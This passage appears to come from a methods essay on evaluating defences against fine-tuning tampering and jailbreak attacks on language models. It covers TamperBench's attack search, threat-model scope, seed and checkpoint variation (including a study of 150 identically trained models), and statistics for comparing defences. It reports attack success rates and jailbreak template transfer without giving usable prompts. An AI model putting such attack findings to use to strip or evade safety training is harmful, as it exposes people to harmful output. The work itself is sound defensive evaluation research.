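Hossain and colleagues designed TamperBench partly in response to problems like these. For most pairs of model and attack, they ran 40 trials with different attack settings. This stops a defence from looking strong just because the default settings suited another model. The search may still not be equally good for every defence, because some may need more than 40 trials before the attack works. For two larger models, they used only 30 trials and 64 harmful examples, yet LoRA attacks reached StrongREJECT scores of 0.86 on Qwen3-32B and 0.93 on Llama-3-70B-Instruct. A longer search could only have raised those scores, so the larger models are vulnerable too.

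The comparison uses the most harmful result from each set of trials among those whose MMLU-Pro score was no more than 10% below the model's score before the attack. This rule excludes models that answer harmful requests but are too damaged to be of much use to an attacker. For example, it excludes the most harmful configuration of one attack, which cut Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

The limit is relative to the model's score before the attack, so it is weaker for defences that have already damaged the model. The released TAR model scored 18% before any attack, so an attacked version had to score only about 16%. The Llama models with CTRL or T-Vaccine started below the level of guessing, so for them the limit hardly tests whether the attack preserved the model's abilities. The search also optimised only for harmfulness and applied the limit afterwards. If a defence makes most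 harmful settings destroy the model's abilities, the attack effectively gets fewer than its 40 trials.

TamperBench reports both the worst case across all attacks and the average across malicious ones. The worst case matters because an attacker needs only one method that works. One attack was the strongest on 14 of the 21 models, but testing with it alone would have understated the risk for the other seven. The average gives a rough idea of how much searching an attacker would have to do.

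One attack changes the model's internal representation of a prompt and leaves the weights alone. Each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack, too much to sweep, so Hossain and colleagues used a single configuration that earlier research had found effective. The attack did comparatively little harm to models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but this doesn't show whether the models were robust to it or the settings suited them badly. A results table should mark such an attack as untuned.

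### Should a narrow claim face a broad test?

A defence can fail against attacks that its inventors never claimed it would resist. CRL, one of the seven defences ported to TamperBench, was meant to resist harmful prompts and attacks on a model's internal states, but most of the benchmark's attacks fine-tune the weights. The released CRL model averaged 0.85 under malicious attacks, the same as the undefended model. This doesn't mean that CRL failed at its intended purpose, but Hossain and colleagues mention that purpose only in an appendix, so a reader of the main results could easily think it did.

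The same problem can affect utility. T-Vaccine's inventors measured how useful a model was after a customer had fine-tuned it for a task, while TamperBench measured this before fine-tuning. TamperBench acknowledges that T-Vaccine may not have been designed to do well on such a test.

Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack on a defence should stay within the defence's stated threat model. An attack that goes beyond it can be valuable research, but it doesn't break the defence. Narrow protection can also be useful. Qi and colleagues compare it with safe ratings, one of which certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, which buyers still find useful. After fine-tuning on harmless data, CRL averaged 0.26 on StrongREJECT, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model, so it may help developers who weaken a model's safety training by accident.

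The case for a broad test is that anyone who downloads a model's weights can change them in any way, including ways that a paper's threat model rules out. If researchers judged every defence only by its own claim, they could make a weak method look successful by narrowing the claim until the method passed. Carlini and colleagues also reject some narrow threat models, and see no justification for the DEEPSEC team's study of an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

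A test within a defence's stated threat model shows whether the inventors' claim is true, and a broader test shows whether the defence is enough for a particular use. Testing outside the threat model is legitimate if the tester says so next to the result and doesn't treat a failure there as disproving the inventors' claim. A developer about to release a model's weights should care more about the broader test, because released weights are practically impossible to withdraw.

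Ported defences often have different threat models, so comparing several of them requires both tests. The tester can first check each defence against the attacks it was meant to resist, and then test all of them against the threats that matter on the target family. Hossain and colleagues did part of this with their weakened attack on Booster and TAR-V. On Qwen3-8B, a tester could reasonably claim only that the tuned port of Booster resists short fine-tuning runs with a little harmful data.

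## Random variation and generalising to a model family

Even when two defences get the same tuning and face equally strong attacks, the gap between them will change when someone repeats the experiment. Chance affects several parts of the experiment, and repeating one part reveals only the variation from that part. A paper that reports "ten runs" therefore has to specify which parts it repeated ten times.

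### Four layers of chance

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Training a defence or running an attack also involves chance, for example in the order of the data. Shuffling the attacker's data alone changed the results for RepNoise. The defence is applied to a checkpoint, a saved set of weights from one training run, and a second run on the same data would produce a different checkpoint. Finally, researchers have to choose which models will represent the family.

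| Layer | How a tester can repeat it |
|---|---|
| Sampling of answers | Ask the same model the same questions again |
| Run of the defence or attack | Train the defence or run the attack again with a new seed |
| Checkpoint | Apply the defence to a model trained again from scratch on the same data |
| Choice of models | Add other sizes and versions from the family |

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how safety scores vary between repeated tests and between fine-tuning seeds. They fine-tuned two language models on harmless instruction data, using five seeds for each combination of model and data, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each fine-tuned model fulfilled. Scores for one fine-tuned model varied enough across five tests that chance in a single test could change a researcher's interpretation. Changing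 the fine-tuning seed added further variation. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

The error bar in most papers covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of test questions or sampled answers. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which is not about security, repeated a training recipe, changing only the seed, with random sampling of answers switched off. The variation between training runs was roughly twice the usual error bar.

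Papers that report several seeds often cover only some of the layers of random variation. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) proposes a defence for language models and repeats one attack five times on each of six models. Each new seed changed both the sampled answers and the attack's search, and the standard deviation between seeds reached 4.8 points. The defence's gain was much larger than that, so the gain is repeatable on those six checkpoints. *TRACE* (2026) trains a detector of harmful text with three seeds but reuses one checkpoint of an earlier component. It states unusually clearly that its results don't measure variation across the full pipeline.

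### Ten runs on one checkpoint

Suppose a tester measures the difference in attack success between two defences on m checkpoints, with r runs on each. The true difference varies between checkpoints with standard deviation σ_c, and repeated runs on one checkpoint vary with standard deviation σ_r. If the checkpoints are a random sample from the family, the standard error of the mean difference is

SE = √( σ_c² / m + σ_r² / (m × r) )

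All runs on a checkpoint share that checkpoint's peculiarities, so extra runs shrink only the second term. For example, suppose σ_c is 6 points and σ_r is 4 points. Ten runs on one checkpoint give a standard error of √(36 + 1.6), or about 6.1 points. Ten runs split evenly across five checkpoints give √(7.2 + 1.6), or about 3.0 points.

| Checkpoints | Runs on each | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
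|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 6.1 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 2.3 |

A tester with one checkpoint can't estimate σ_c and may not notice the problem. The ten results would have an apparent standard error of 4/√10, or about 1.3 points, so a 5-point lead would look almost four standard errors from zero. For a claim about the family, the same lead is less than one standard error from zero.

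The figure of 1.3 is correct for a narrower claim about that one checkpoint. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguish a trained model, which they call an artifact, from the procedure that produced it, which includes the architecture, the data and the way the initial weights are set. They trained BERT, an early language model, 25 times with different seeds so that researchers could test claims about the procedure. A company choosing a defence for Llama-3-8B-Instruct needs to know only about the artifact, so ten runs on one checkpoint are worthwhile.

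Claims about a family are harder to support, because the standard error formula assumes that the models were sampled at random, and testers tend to pick whatever fits on their hardware. Developers also usually release only one pretraining run for each size, so models such as Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B differ in size as well as by chance. A standard error calculated from such models is only a rough guide to the rest of the family, and it can't cover a size or version that the tester would never have picked.

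### 150 models that differ by data, run and seed

Until recently there was little evidence on how much the checkpoint layer matters for safety. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeating pretraining on the same data, followed by the same safety training, would produce a model vulnerable to the same attacks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. In the much shorter post-training stage, it learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

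They started with DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained on 25 data recipes. A recipe is a body of text plus the choices about how to filter and mix it. For each recipe, they took three one-billion-parameter models that differed only in the seed that set the initial weights and data order. They then ran the same post-training twice on each of these 75 models, with the examples in a different order each time, which made 150 models.

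Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get round safety training. Chang and colleagues sampled 20 answers per prompt and used a classifier to identify refusals. This gave every model a profile, consisting of the share of answers to each prompt that were not refusals. They then correlated the profiles of every pair of models. Since 20 answers measure each share imprecisely, even two identical models would correlate at less than 1, so they corrected for this noise:

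corrected correlation = r / √( ρ_a × ρ_b )

Here r is the measured correlation, and ρ_a and ρ_b are the reliabilities of the two profiles, estimated by comparing each model's odd-numbered answers with its even-numbered ones.

| What the two models share | Mean corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
| The same data recipe, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
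| Neither the data recipe nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 recipes. Tests on one recipe with models of 150 and 300 million parameters also showed a large drop after a new pretraining run.

Reusing the original seed raised the correlation between models only slightly. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the models twice more from its own seed, with the same initial weights and data order. After post-training, models from these runs correlated with the original's, and with each other, at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.814 for models of the same recipe with different seeds. Graphics processors don't always carry out the same calculation in the same way, and in a separate test the weights of runs with the same seed differed after one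 training step. Another team therefore can't recreate the checkpoint from a published pretraining seed and needs the weights themselves.

The study also covered 91 attack templates, reusable texts that can wrap many different requests. The template that worked best on one model was still the best in 67% of pairs after a new post-training seed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining seed. Even when one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed 25.3% of the time on a model from another pretraining run on the same data, compared with 2.2% after a new post-training seed. A tester who finds the strongest attack on one checkpoint and reuses it on four others may therefore miss stronger attacks on those four. Repeating the attack search on each checkpoint is safer.

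The training data had more effect on how often attacks on a model succeeded than on which prompts worked. Recipes accounted for 49% of the variance in average vulnerability, pretraining runs for 32% and post-training seeds for 19%. But when Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of the comparisons ranked the recipes in the opposite order to their six-model averages.

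Chang and colleagues also estimated how much each source of variation contributes to the standard error of a recipe's average vulnerability. The standard deviation was 2.7 points between pretraining runs and 2.1 points between post-training seeds. With one pretraining run and one post-training seed, the standard error was 3.44 points. Using four post-training seeds reduced it only to 2.93, while two pretraining runs with one seed each reduced it to 2.43, and three reduced it to 1.99. The margins of error on these estimates are wide, and they don't claim that pretraining varied more than post-training. Sampling of answers contributed only 0.15 points, because each average covered thousands of prompts with 20 answers each. A test with 100 prompts and one answer each would have far more sampling noise.

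The largest models in the study by Chang and colleagues have one billion parameters, far fewer than the models most people use, and the results may not hold for larger ones. Checking this would take a lot of computing, since one 7-billion-parameter pretraining run in an earlier study by another team took about 15,000 hours on A100 processors. All the models came from one collection, and nearly all had the same safety data, though the main result held when Chang and colleagues replaced that data for one recipe. The classifier also missed many refusals, and an audit lowered its estimate of the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. Human labels for 1,200 answers from four models still showed that models from the same pretraining run were more alike.

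The study's most important limit for ported defences is that it compared models rather than added defences. Every model had safety training, but nobody applied two competing defences to each checkpoint and measured the gap between their scores. That gap might vary less than the models' own vulnerability, because a checkpoint that is easy to attack under either defence adds about the same amount to both scores. It might also vary more, if one defence depends on internal features that differ between pretraining runs. The study gives a good reason to test several checkpoints, but its standard deviations can't be used in a comparison of defences.

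### Evidence from tests of defences

In their backdoor survey, Abad and colleagues ran ten independent trials of each defence against BadNets, an early attack that adds a visible patch to images. They used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 with 0.5% of the images poisoned. Clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but attack success fluctuated widely for more than half of them, so stable accuracy doesn't show that the security result is stable. The experiment covers only one attack and one convolutional network, and it doesn't separate the randomness of the attack from that of the defence.

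Sampling alone can also change a defence's lead. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, rescale the weights that are most involved when a model receives an order to lie, so that it answers honestly anyway. The edit itself involves no randomness. With the settings from their initial search, they generated the answers three times with different sampling seeds and compared the honesty rate with that of the strongest alternative on each model:

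| Model | Lead with each seed (points) | Lead with all three pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.5, 3.4, 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.9, 0.8, 3.4 | 3.7 |
| Falcon3-3B | 6.1, 6.1, 11.1 | 7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.3, 0.8, 1.5 | 1.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | −3.1, −9.2, −8.8 | −7.0 |

On Llama, Phi and Falcon, the single-seed leads ranged from 0.8 to 11.1 points. Some of that range reflects real differences between models, but the lead on Phi alone varied from 0.8 to 6.9 points. On OLMo, it was unclear from the first seed whether the method was behind, but pooling all three seeds showed that it was. The average lead over the five models would be positive, which would hide the deficit on OLMo. The three seeds also don't show whether the results would hold for other checkpoints, because each model's weights stayed the same.

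*Breaking the Assumptions* gives evidence on the choice of models. It tested five defences against the same 100 single-prompt attacks on six models, and a sixth defence against attacks spread over a conversation. Against the single-prompt attacks, the ranking of the models hardly changed with the defence. Granite 4.1 and Phi-4 were the two most vulnerable every time, and they swapped places only once. The ranking of the defences did change between models, as these attack success rates show:

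| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% |
| Erase-and-Check | 20% | 43% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | 36% | 28% |
| Semantic Smoothing | 32% | 62.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 11% | 52% |

Self-Denoised Smoothing was the best defence on Granite and the second worst on Phi-4, so a team that tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. The stable ranking of models deserves less weight because the other four models refused all 100 attacks without any defence. Tests on those four can show whether a defence does harm, but not whether it helps.

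Some of the changes in the table may not come from the defences. The perplexity filter never flagged a prompt, so testing it amounted to repeating the undefended test. Attack success on Phi-4 still fell from 24% to 11%. This 13-point fall is almost as large as the 14-point rise with SmoothLLM, which the paper attributes to the defence. The 28-point fall on Granite with Self-Denoised Smoothing is harder to explain by random variation. A comparison can deliberately include a similar control by testing the undefended model twice and measuring the difference between the results.

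Niloy and Rahaman (2026) warn in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* that a defence can behave very differently on another model, and they recommend testing every defence on the model that will use it. Their main evidence is a defence that paraphrases each prompt before it reaches the model. It reduced attack success from 45% to 5% on Llama-3.1-8B, but on Mistral-7B the rate rose from 50% to 60%.

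The study attacked seven models but tested defences on only two of them, with 20 prompts and one answer per prompt. The rise on Mistral-7B was from 10 to 12 successful attacks, which Niloy and Rahaman acknowledge is too small to support a strong claim. The fall on Llama-3.1-8B is too large to be sampling noise, but the program that scored the defences looked for refusal phrases with straight apostrophes, so it missed refusals with curly ones. In the main experiment, at least 49 of the 102 successful attacks it counted on Llama-3.1-8B were really refusals. The advice to test on the target model is sound, but this experiment can't show how often defences fail to transfer. A safety reminder in the system prompt worked well on both models, though Niloy and Rahaman rightly write that results from two models can't establish that it is portable.

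### Reporting the comparison

The two defences should face the same prompts on the same checkpoints, and the paper should report the difference for each pair. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question, because some questions are hard for every model and this shared difficulty cancels out. For n prompts, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error as

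paired SE = √( Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1) / n )

where dᵢ is the difference between the two scores on prompt i and d̄ is the average difference. Suppose that attacks succeed on 30 of 200 prompts against the old defence and on 20 against the new one, and that 15 of these prompts succeed against both. The difference is 5 points. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated gives a standard error of 3.3 points, while the paired formula gives 2.2, so the same data provide noticeably stronger evidence.

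Treating repeated answers to one prompt as independent makes the standard error too small, according to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations. The tester can average the answers to each prompt before applying the formula. Related mistakes seem common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

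The paired formula still covers only the choice of prompts. For a claim that goes beyond one checkpoint, the checkpoint has to be the unit of analysis. In this invented example, a tester runs both defences twice on each of five checkpoints and averages the two runs:

| Checkpoint | Fall in attack success from old to new defence (points) |
|---|---|
| A | 9 |
| B | 2 |
| C | −3 |
| D | 8 |
| E | 4 |

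The mean is 4 points and the standard deviation is 4.8, so the standard error is 4.8/√5, or about 2.2. The spread between the averages already includes the variation between runs, so the tester doesn't have to estimate σ_c and σ_r separately. With only five checkpoints, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors in each direction, which gives −2 to 10 points. The new defence did better on four of the five checkpoints, but it could still be slightly worse on average. Testing only checkpoint A would have shown a 9-point improvement.

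Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap accounts for variation in both checkpoints and prompts. It draws a new set of checkpoints at random from those tested, allowing repeats, and keeps both defences' results on each checkpoint together. It draws a new set of prompts in the same way, then recalculates the mean difference between the defences. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of these differences form the interval. If the two defences can't run on the same checkpoints, the method draws checkpoints separately for each, which usually gives a wider interval. The method works poorly with very few checkpoints, since three checkpoints allow only ten different sets, and the individual results are then more informative than an interval.

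A comparison should also report failed runs separately and show how much they could change the result. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, 43 of the 600 runs of Self-Denoised Smoothing ended in software errors, and the published average of 10.7% covers only the completed runs. If all 43 had been successful attacks, the average would have been between 15% and 18%, which is worse than the 13.3% without a defence. An error that returns no answer stops the attack, but it also keeps an honest user from getting an answer. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues had a related problem in some of their comparisons, where a method had no setting that left the model usable. In those cases they used the unedited model's result for the method, which is sensible because a user would have to do without the defence.

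A paper that compares many defences also needs to allow for the number of comparisons. Six defences make 15 pairs. If none of the defences really differed and the 15 tests were independent, there would still be a 54% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5% level. The *evalci* library therefore adjusts for all the pairs, including those the user might prefer not to report.

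The conclusion should name the models. For the invented example, it could read: "On five checkpoints of one small vision transformer, trained on the same data, attack success was 4 points lower with the new defence (95% interval −2 to 10)." A claim about vision transformers in general would need tests on other sizes and training methods. If a large language model has only one released checkpoint, the tester can repeat the defence and the attack on that checkpoint and limit the claim to it. Smaller models that researchers have pretrained several times, such as those in DataDecide, can give some idea of how much the gap between the two defences varies between pretraining runs.
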